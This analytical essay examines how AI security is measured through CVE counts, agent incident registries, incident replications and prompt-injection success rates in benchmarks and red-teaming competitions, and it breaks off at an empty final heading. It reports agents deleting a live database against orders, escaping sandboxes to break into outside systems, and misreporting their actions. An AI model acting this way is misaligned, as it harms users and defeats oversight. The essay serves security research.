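AI-related entries in the CVE catalogue rose 34.6%, from 1,583 in 2024 to 2,130 in 2025. Entries about agents rose much faster, from 74 to 263. These figures come from *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. A CVE entry shows only that somebody found a flaw, reported it and got a number for it. The total also rises when there are more products or when more people search them for flaws, so the increase doesn't by itself show that AI systems became a third less secure in a year.

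### Adjusting for general growth

The whole catalogue grew too, from 40,844 new entries in 2024 to 48,164 in 2025, or by 17.9%. Had AI-related entries merely kept pace, 2025 would have brought

> 1,583 × 48,164 ÷ 40,844 ≈ 1,867

The actual figure is 263 higher. About half of the 547 additional entries are therefore what the growth of the catalogue alone would predict. (The excess equals the number of agent entries in 2025 only by chance.)

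The same calculation works for every year in TrendAI's series:

| Year | All new CVEs | AI-related | Expected from general growth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18,672 | 178 | – | – |
| 2019 | 19,200 | 201 | 183 | +18 |
| 2020 | 19,776 | 194 | 207 | −13 |
| 2021 | 22,304 | 539 | 219 | +320 |
| 2022 | 26,491 | 569 | 640 | −71 |
| 2023 | 29,357 | 692 | 631 | +61 |
| 2024 | 40,844 | 1,583 | 963 | +620 |
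| 2025 | 48,164 | 2,130 | 1,867 | +263 |

The last column shows that AI-related entries still grew faster than the rest in 2025, but by a much smaller margin than the year before. This doesn't support the label Girnus and colleagues give 2025, "sustained acceleration".

AI-related entries nearly tripled in 2021 because Google systematically audited TensorFlow, its toolkit for building machine learning models. Girnus and colleagues call this spike artificial. The adjustment can't remove it, because the audit added entries for AI software and not for the rest of the catalogue. The yearly count never fell back afterwards, so the measured growth depends heavily on the starting year. AI-related entries grew elevenfold from 2020 to 2025, but only fourfold from 2021 to 2025. Anyone who publishes such a series should note large audits beside the years they affect.

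Entries with a high or critical score made up about 30% of AI-related entries in both years, although TrendAI also reports that severe flaws are accelerating. The number of these entries rose from 484 to 641, but the number scored critical fell from 141 to 124. These comparisons are uncertain because nearly half of the entries since 2018 have no score.

### What TrendAI counts as AI

Just over half of the 6,086 AI-related entries since 2018 concern graphics processors and other hardware, including Nvidia's drivers. A flaw in a graphics driver can matter as much to someone who plays games on the hardware as to someone who runs models on it. Entries in this group rose 21.6% in 2025, only slightly faster than the catalogue as a whole.

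The smaller groups are more useful for tracking new architectures. Entries about tools and applications for language models rose from 419 to 756. Entries about agents rose from 74 to 263, which is 176 more than the 87 expected from general growth. Many of these may still be ordinary software flaws, since Ma and colleagues found only 41 that needed a model among 2,888 records. The groups also overlap, so adding them up gives 8,204 entries instead of 6,086.

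TrendAI sorted the entries with a keyword filter followed by a language model. Its description of the method gives no error rate, and the figures for MCP servers appear to contain an error. The report lists 102 MCP entries, 95 of them from 2025 and none from 2024. If the series covers only 2018 to 2025, the other seven must predate 2024, but MCP didn't exist until November 2024. Perhaps the filter caught older products with the same abbreviation, or the total includes some entries from January 2026, when the team queried its database. Seven entries hardly affect the overall total, but they are 7% of this group, so it is worth asking for the list of entries before quoting a growth rate for a small category.

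The series includes flaws whether or not anyone has attacked them, so it can't show whether attackers are targeting AI systems as they come into real use. Girnus and colleagues interpret the shift towards flaws in applications as a sign that they are.

### More flaws or more searching

TrendAI forecast 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related entries for 2026 and said these entries could exceed 5% of the catalogue. Both forecasts date from before the catalogue's growth sped up.

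*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at NIST and at universities in France and the United States, counts all CVE entries, not only those about AI. The total for January through October rose from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October.

At that rate of growth, AI-related entries would have to reach about 4,800 in 2026 to keep pace with the rest. TrendAI's two forecasts can no longer both come true, because 5% of the entries published by October is already 4,487. Even 3,600 AI-related entries would mean that AI's share had fallen. Someone would have to count the 2026 entries with TrendAI's keywords and model to find out what happened, and Lbath and colleagues didn't do that.

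AI systems had begun to find flaws in real software without human help, and several of the measurements are consistent with a large increase in searching for flaws. Software itself is unlikely to have become twice as flawed in a year.

The age of the flaws is the best clue to why reports increased. From July to October 2026, the monthly number of reported severe flaws that were at least ten years old was 6 to 11 times its 2025 level. Those flaws were not new, so more were reported because people looked harder or had better tools. However, the researchers could date most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2% to 3% of the others.

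The number of entries that suppliers and projects issued for their own products grew 2.8-fold from a year earlier, after never growing more than 1.3-fold in a year between 2019 and 2025. Entries from third parties, such as bug bounty programmes, grew 1.6-fold. Suppliers could always read their own code, so the increase in their entries again points to better tools or more effort. Six issuers, including GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel project, account for two thirds of the total increase, so a policy change at one of them could noticeably change the overall count.

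There is little direct evidence of how much AI contributed to the increase. Entries that credit an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, which accounts for roughly 4% of the overall increase. The true share is probably higher because most entries don't name the tool, but Lbath and colleagues don't determine how much higher.

Flaws found through more searching can still be serious. The share of entries with a high or critical score rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, and it also rose in comparisons of the same issuers and the same types of flaw.

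The time to fix a flaw and the time until someone attacks it haven't noticeably changed. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Among flaws added to the list within 90 days of their CVE entry, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year since 2022. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have absorbed the extra work, or that attackers may not yet be using these AI systems on a large scale.

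The age test is less useful for AI products, since most software built around language models is only a few years old. A tracker could instead hold search effort constant by running the same tool with the same budget on each year's release of the same products. The results would include only what that tool can find, but year-to-year changes would reflect changes in the products better than changes in the CVE total do.

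### What different incident collections count

Two of the newest incident collections, the Agent Incident Registry and the catalogue behind ROGUE-AI, cover only agents. The ROGUE-AI project rebuilds reported incidents to test their causes. Several other collections have a broader scope.

| Collection | What an entry can be | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system | Public reports, mostly news |
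| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | An incident or a hazard | News articles, which it groups by event |
| AIAAIC, on AI, algorithms and automation | An incident or a controversy | Public sources that its editors select |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An incident from the AI Incident Database, with new labels | The AI Incident Database |
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, campaign or vulnerability that involves an agent-specific mechanism | 17 kinds of public source |
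| ROGUE-AI | A tool action by an agent that caused harm or served an attacker | Six rounds of web searches |

The agent collections are small, with 487 records in the registry and 253 in ROGUE-AI, while the news-based databases list thousands of incidents.

Whether EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, counts as an incident depends on the definition. Microsoft knew of no customer the attack had harmed, so under the OECD's definitions it would be a hazard rather than an incident. Both agent collections include it as a demonstration. It doesn't belong in a count of how often agents have harmed people, but researchers studying ways to attack agents should keep it in their data.

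Adding the collections together would count many events more than once. The MIT tracker reuses the AI Incident Database, the registry's compilers searched existing incident databases, and both agent collections contain EchoLeak.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events made public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. These remained from 602 candidates, gathered from sources such as security advisories, court records and news reports, after 115 duplicates were merged. Each record must have a working link and a quotation that establishes the event, and another 52 leads were left out because they lacked this support. The quotation proves that somebody made the claim, but not that every detail is true.

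A campaign with many victims gets one record, and so does a flaw that harmed nobody. The records also differ in how they became public:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Kumar and colleagues focus on the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm, meaning a real party suffered a consequence.

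The 24% share of records that involve harm mainly reflects the mix of sources. Of the 336 records, 94 describe attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, and 78 of those involved harm. The other 242 are disclosures and demonstrations, and three of those involved harm. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would drop to 19%, but nobody would be safer. The share also isn't the chance that an agent will cause harm, because agents that run without trouble never get a record and the figure doesn't account for how many agents are in use.

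Of the 336 records, 75 come from Embrace The Red, a blog where a security researcher publishes flaws in AI products. None of those 75 involves realized harm, and excluding them raises the share of records with realized harm to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The mix of sources also affects the comparison of realized harm across levels of autonomy. Realized harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, but 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the share of records with realized harm ranged from 34% to 45% and did not rise steadily with autonomy.

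One person assigned or settled the original labels. A second person checked all of them but could see the first person's choices, so there is no independent measure of agreement. The compilers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

The registry is most useful as a list of possible failures. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every InjecAgent case starts with an instruction planted by an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still be prone to the failures in the 92 registry records that involve no attacker.

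### Rebuilding reported incidents

An incident database can repeat a news report's mistake for years. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to collect 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and compare each record with the most detailed source available. They confirmed 168 records as written and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of the two, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

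Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 met two further conditions: an action the agent chose had caused the harm, and reproducing the incident would not require training a model. The researchers rebuilt 96 of these as 108 offline replications. Nearly all the replications had a control, a copy meant to lack only the supposed cause.

In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database although the customer had forbidden changes. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. In the replication, running the program's tests wipes the shared database, while in the control the tests use a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Software determined the outcome by inspecting the database,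 because agents often misreport what they did.

Wang and colleagues say that they reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the replications, a figure that needs unpacking:

| When the harm occurred | Replications |
|---|---|
| With at least one of five current models, in the main runs | 57 |
| Only with an older or weaker model | 23 |
| Only in later rounds, after changes such as more time or a missing product detail | 16 |
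| Never | 12 |

The first row amounts to 53%, and a single harmful session was enough to count. Across all the main sessions, the five models caused harm 18% to 33% of the time, compared with at most 1% in the controls. The 89% is good evidence that most of the reports describe failures that can happen, but it doesn't measure how often they happen.

Failure to reproduce an incident is only weak evidence against the report. EchoLeak is among the 12 incidents the researchers could not reproduce, although Microsoft had confirmed and fixed it. Most of the 12 reports leave out what the agent had read or done before the harmful step, so the researchers had to guess.

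In many harmful sessions, the task called for the harmful step or the agent never saw the danger. A warning helped if it included both the danger and the consequence, such as that the tests would delete the live database. With such a warning after each tool result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions (2.5%), compared with 58% when the warning gave the fact without the consequence. The other models improved less and still caused harm in up to 62% of sessions.

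AI agents also did much of the building and reviewing. In a check of 26 replications, the automatic reviews and tests caught all 8 faulty ones but rejected 11 of the 18 sound ones. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals, its versions agreed with the originals on only 6.

### Incidents without an outside attacker

Wang and colleagues found that 72 of the 199 incidents had caused harm in real use. Of those, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. By contrast, 88 of the 89 demonstrations by researchers on products had an attacker, and 76 were prompt injections.

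The trend depends on this distinction too.

| | 2025 | January–October 2026 | Per month, 2025 | Per month, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an attacker | 50 | 59 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| Without an attacker | 13 | 77 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| Total | 63 | 136 | 5.3 | 13.6 |

Of the 73 additional incidents, 64 had no attacker, so a tracker that recorded only the total could easily give the false impression that attacks on agents had more than doubled. Some of the increase may also come from greater interest in such failures, since a company that once treated a deleted database as an embarrassing accident may now write about it as an AI incident.

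Several events in 2026 are hard to place in either row. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's, though no one had directed them to. Lbath and colleagues mention similar events with models from Anthropic and Meta, both in the developers' own use and in outside evaluations. In September, Australia's government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals.

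The July event was an attack from Hugging Face's perspective, but someone who tracks attacks on AI systems would call it a failure without an attacker, because no outsider had manipulated OpenAI's agents. Two careful people would therefore fill in a single yes-or-no "attacker" field differently. Two fields would be better, one for whether an outsider attacked the AI system and one for whether the AI system attacked anybody else, each with "unknown" as a possible answer. A third field should record whether the event began in a test or in ordinary use, because 30 of the 199 incidents took place in developers' evaluation environments.

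Labels need checking even when a field is well defined. Wang and colleagues had a second model relabel the 72 real-use incidents, and for six of them its label for whether an attacker was present differed from the original.

### The missing denominator

Road-safety statistics relate deaths to the distance people drive. For AI there is no public figure for how many agents are in use or how many tasks they carry out. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw incident count mixes three quantities, which one can write as a product:

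> recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share recorded

- **Exposure** is the number of opportunities for harm, such as tasks that agents carry out.
- **Harm rate** is the number of incidents per opportunity.
- **Share recorded** is the fraction of incidents that reach the database.

The same rise in recorded incidents can accompany a fall or a rise in the harm rate, depending on how the share of incidents recorded changes. Suppose recorded incidents double while agents carry out three times as many tasks. The harm rate has fallen by a third if the share recorded stays the same, but has risen by a third if that share has halved.

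Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers because a constant bias cancels out in a comparison between years. News-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English, but media attention doesn't stay constant. For example, journalists may cover a new kind of failure the first time it happens but not the fiftieth.

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. For agents, the question could be how many of the companies whose coding agents read outside bug reports lost credentials through planted text in 2026. They then estimate exposure and harm separately. They call the trend "mitigating" if exposure grows while the harm rate falls, and "escalating" if both grow. They advise against giving an estimate when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a hundredfold,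 which may well be the case for the coding-agent question at present.

One search of the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Three of the 12 were safety tests, and three others combined many cases, one of them drawing on an OpenAI statement about its users. The estimated number of harmful conversations behind the entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. The entries rose sixfold while the estimated harm rose at least 5,000-fold, mostly because of how a few sources described the harm.

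*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure incidents relative to use. Many of its contributors work in insurance, and Trout's company underwrites AI risk. The paper combines four measures of incidents into one index: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic. It compares this with a usage index based on measures such as the number of users, messages and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by a factor of 3.8 and the usage index by a factor of 19.3, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

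The fall remained in 44 of 45 versions of the analysis that left out one or two of the data sources, but leaving out a source doesn't correct a bias that the remaining ones share. Underreporting could explain the whole fall only if the share of incidents recorded had dropped to about a fifth of its 2023 level. Such a large drop is conceivable when use grows so quickly and the press loses interest in routine failures.

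The incident index also counts things that are hardly incidents, such as accounts Anthropic banned, possibly before they did any harm. The numerator and denominator match most closely in the data from a single company, OpenAI. Its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three yearly data points can't establish a trend and that the measures mostly concern consumers. The index also doesn't separate attacks from other failures, so it can't show whether agents have become harder to attack.

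An operator can measure its own system much better, because it can count the tasks. For example, an agent might handle 40,000 emails in one quarter and follow planted instructions in two of them, then handle 100,000 the next quarter and follow planted instructions in three. The rate would have improved from 5 to 3 per 100,000 emails, though with so few cases the drop could be luck.

### Where researchers look

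Counts of research papers have a similar bias. Of the 85 papers that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, 56 dealt with an agent's inputs, 35 with its reasoning and memory, 24 with its communication, and only 4 with its actions, such as misuse of tools or escape from an isolated environment. A paper could count in more than one group. Papers on attacks outnumbered those on defences by 3.9 to 1.

Hossain and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience. A researcher can test a malicious prompt with only access to a model, but studying harmful actions requires building a complete agent with tools and something it can damage. So the small number of papers on actions isn't evidence that actions are safe. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, data loss was the most common harm in real use, occurring in 32 of 72 incidents.

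The same review shows that changing the unit of counting can reverse a ranking. In a table that counts each occurrence of a vulnerability type, tool manipulation comes first with 54 occurrences, ahead of adversarial perturbations with 42. By number of papers, the group that contains tool manipulation comes last. Anyone who quotes a figure from such a review should check whether it counts occurrences or papers.

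### Keeping a series comparable

A tracker will have to update its definitions as systems change, and the safest way to switch is to count at least one year under both the old and new definitions. Suppose a database had 200 incidents in 2026 under its old definition and 260 under a new one that includes near misses, then 312 in 2027 under the new one. The increase is 20%, from 260 to 312, but someone who compares 312 with 200 will report 56%. A new reporting duty, such as New York's from 2027, also inflates the apparent increase, so the tracker should mark which entries came only through the new channel.

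Counts for recent periods are also too low at first, because a flaw that a supplier learns about in October may not become public until spring, and a compiler may find an incident years after it happened. Comparing everything now known about 2025 with the still incomplete record for 2026 therefore makes 2026 look too quiet. Saving a dated copy of the database each quarter solves this by letting analysts compare 2026 as known at the end of October 2026 with 2025 as known at the end of October 2025.

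## Testing whether newer systems are easier or harder to attack

Incident counts can't show whether a new model resists attacks better than the one it replaces, because the amount of use, the reporting and the attackers all change too. A controlled test can, but the result depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, has at least four published attack success rates for prompt injection:

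| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts in a public competition | 0.5% |
| 2,679 attacks that had worked on some model in that competition | 2.5% |
| One very strong attack from an older benchmark | 4.7% |
| An automated attacker against a browser agent without added safeguards | 8.0% |

The two lowest figures come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the third. Anthropic published the last one itself, along with a rate of 1.4% for the same agent with improved safeguards. These figures can all be correct because the tests differ. For example, the competition rate includes beginners' failed drafts, while the next two tests use only attacks already chosen for their strength.

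### What to hold fixed

To compare two versions of the mail assistant, a tester should first write down one goal for the attacker, such as getting a particular private message sent to an outside address. Small changes to the goal can change the measured success rate. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Most scenarios also required the attacker to hide the action from the user, and the success rate with that requirement was 8.5%.

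Both versions need the same permissions, because an assistant that can't send mail will pass this test whatever its model does. They also need the same surrounding software. In Anthropic's browser tests, Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor Sonnet 4.5 both had a rate of 13.8% without added safeguards. Improved safeguards cut the rates to 2.0% and 1.9%. A tester who gave the new safeguards only to Sonnet 4.5 would have credited the model with an improvement that came entirely from the software.

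Even a setting within the model can make it harder to attack in one environment and easier in another. Many models can use extended thinking, generating a long stretch of reasoning before they act. In tests Anthropic published in July 2026, extended thinking lowered the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in a browser.

The tester should also use a fixed number of attempts and measure how many ordinary tasks each version completes, because an assistant that ignores all incoming mail will never follow a planted instruction. The strict version of CaMeL completed few ordinary tasks, but it would look like the best defence against agent data injection in a table that left this out. A complete result for one version could be 12 successful attacks in 8,000 attempts, at least one success in 3 of 40 scenarios, and 88% of ordinary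 tasks completed.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts don't influence one another, then

> chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

- **p** is the success rate per attempt.
- **n** is the number of attempts.

With p = 1%, the attacker fails a single attempt 99% of the time. The chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

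| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

The same formula shows that a run of failed attacks proves little. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so at 95% confidence the tester can rule out only rates above about 3%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so claiming a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 attempts without a success.

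### When attempts are not independent

Real attempts influence one another or share a cause, which can make the formula badly wrong. Four published results can be used to check it because they include both a rate per attempt and a rate for many attempts. The first comes from The Decoder's report, and the other three come from Anthropic's tests of July 2026.

| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Observed |
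|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The formula overestimates every time, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the computer-use test, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. The 0.54% corresponds to 15 successes, all in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded 7.5% of the time. Testers should report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success, since neither can be worked out from the other.

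Attempts can also become more successful over time as an attacker learns from failures, or less successful if an operator notices the first attempts and blocks the rest. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants' learning had less effect overall than one might expect.

The same caution applies across companies. If ten companies run the same model, an attack that works on one is likely to work on several others, so their chances of a break-in are not independent.

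### From AgentDojo to public competitions

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, was an early standard test of indirect prompt injection. It gives an agent 97 tasks with simulated tools and plants instructions in the tools' output. It doesn't cover coding agents or agents that operate a screen, and its standard attacks don't change. Choi and colleagues found that hardly any of these attacks worked on GPT-5.2, so doing well against them is very weak evidence that a new model is secure.

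Public red-teaming competitions supply new attacks by awarding prizes to people who successfully attack systems with the developers' permission. Two large ones ran on the security company Gray Swan's platform. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the first, held in spring 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues describe its successor.

| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
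|---|---|---|
| Held | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three weeks in late 2025 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attacks | Direct requests in the chat and indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection, usually with a requirement to hide it |

Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4% for the earlier competition and 3.2% for the later one. The models, the scenarios and the definition of success all differed between the two, so the similar rates are not evidence that nothing had improved.

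Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7% per user session, and a session can contain several attempts. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in a much newer model, which had few failures when attacks arrived through the chat and more when they came through tools and outside content. A single "prompt injection" rate that combines direct and indirect attacks will depend mostly on the proportion of each.

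Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark called ART and ran it on 19 models. With a single attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. After ten attacks, most models broke them in close to 100%. These results show how widely the attacks worked at the time, but a randomly chosen attack would have succeeded much less often.

Dziemian and colleagues planted each attack in a fixed place, such as an email or a code comment. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also judged whether the agent's answer hid that action. The attack success rate was 4.82% for agents that use tools through text, 3.13% for agents that operate a screen and 2.51% for coding agents. The rate was much higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it operated a screen, at 16.2%.

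The attackers had unusual advantages, because they could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The bound holds for an average attacker but not for a skilled one, because the rate averages skilled attackers' successes with everyone else's failures. An attempt that would have worked also counted as a failure if the participant never asked for a verdict. The share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded is less sensitive to this, and it was 35% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

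Attacks that beat the strongest model, Opus 4.5, were the most useful to an attacker. The 44 selected from that group succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the selected attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A team that can run only a few hundred trials should start with attacks that beat a robust model.

Of the 2,679 selected attacks in this study, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, because participants had developed some of the attacks against it. But the selection included at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so at most 369 were developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked, so did about 36% of the rest, which means Gemini 3 Pro was clearly harder to attack with this set.

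Neither competition found that more capable models are reliably harder to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than capability.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a smaller contest held in September 2025, with 217 active players and 11 tasks. About 98% of players solved the introductory task, and about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. Some players may have run out of time or interest, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the defences.

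According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran its competition again several times up to August 2026, and a three-week public bounty now covers agents as customers use them, including the software around the model. The report calls the bounty the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, but one of the sponsors produced the report.

### Results from two developers

In spring 2026, developers were still hard to compare. VentureBeat found that Anthropic published prompt injection results for four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsers), OpenAI published a single score for one setting, and Google published none for its Gemini 3 models.

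In a system card, a developer describes the tests it ran on a new model. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 separates three settings. The table shows the attack success rate without added safeguards before each arrow and the rate with them after it. All four models used extended thinking.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% | 31.5% → 0.08% |
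| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.82% → 0.46% | 29.7% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 2.25% → 1.46% | 0.93% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.54% → 0.25% | 3.70% → 0% |

The attacker had 200 attempts in each of 40 coding and 14 computer-use scenarios, and 10 in each of 129 browser scenarios. Opus 5 was much harder to attack than Opus 4.8 in every setting. But a newer model isn't safer in every setting. Mythos 5 was among the hardest models to attack in coding and computer use, yet without safeguards it was almost as easy to attack in a browser as Opus 4.8.

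The coding figures may make the new models look more secure than they are. Anthropic ran those attacks with Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that had already practised on "a previous set of models". If Opus 4.8 was in that set, part of the higher attack success rate against it comes from that practice.

VentureBeat reports that an earlier system card, from February 2026, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a rate of 0% in coding. Either Opus 4.8 was far weaker than Opus 4.6 or, more likely, the test had become harder in between. Figures from different cards aren't comparable unless the developer confirms that the test stayed the same.

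The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the browser tests in which no attack succeeded, but those results don't support so broad a claim. They apply only with auto mode, which checks both incoming text and the agent's actions. If the 1,290 failed attempts were independent, they would rule out a success rate above about 0.2%. If all ten attempts in a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 129 observations, and the limit is about 2.3%.

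OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the share of indirect prompt injection attacks the model resisted in an internal test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train the model and to test it, so some of the improvement may be specific to that attacker's style. For jailbreaks, OpenAI took half the test prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. Doing the same for prompt injection would make that result more convincing.

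Another OpenAI test shows how much one model's rates can vary. In it, an agent on a browsing task finds a message board with instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, followed them 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so 52% isn't a typical rate.

Both developers also report results on attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions, as the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts:

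| Model | Anthropic's card, 1,130 attacks | OpenAI's card, 1,810 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

These figures suggest that Opus 5 is harder to attack than Astra, but they don't show that it is four times as hard. OpenAI used a larger set that included later attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on it. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested its own models without them. Within each card, the newest model is clearly harder to attack than its predecessor, though GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5. Smaller versions of GPT-5.6 were easier to attack than both of those models, at 30.4% and 43.9%.

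OpenAI's card gives no separate figures for coding, tools and computer use, so readers can't tell whether Astra is weak in one setting, as Mythos 5 is in the browser. Neither card reports its attack rates alongside the share of ordinary tasks completed in the same scenarios.

Outsiders checked only some of these results. Gray Swan developed its benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers, and Gray Swan itself evaluated Astra. Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own models. It also ran the coding and computer-use tests with an outside attack tool, and the browser test was entirely internal. Earlier Anthropic cards included a live bounty in which outsiders attacked the latest model, but the bounty for Opus 5 wasn't ready when its card came out.

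### Why fixed tests age

ART stopped being useful for testing Claude models in little over a year. In 2025 its attacks succeeded against nearly every model within ten tries. By mid-2026 Claude models had scored nearly perfectly for several releases, and Anthropic stopped reporting the results. OpenAI has also dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

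A perfect score on an old test can mean that a model has become robust, or that its developer trained it on similar attacks. Zou and colleagues planned to keep the ART benchmark private to limit such training. Dziemian and colleagues instead give each developer the attacks that worked on its own models, so it can fix the weaknesses. This helps users, but it makes those attacks a weaker test of the developer's next model.

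The remedy is to add new attacks regularly and run them on the old model as well. If OpenAI had instead compared Astra's 8.5% with the 20.0% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the older set, the chance of a break-in would seem to have fallen by 58%. When both models are tested on the newer set, the fall is 69%. Old attacks are still worth running to check that a weakness hasn't returned, but passing them shouldn't count as progress.

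### Attackers who adapt

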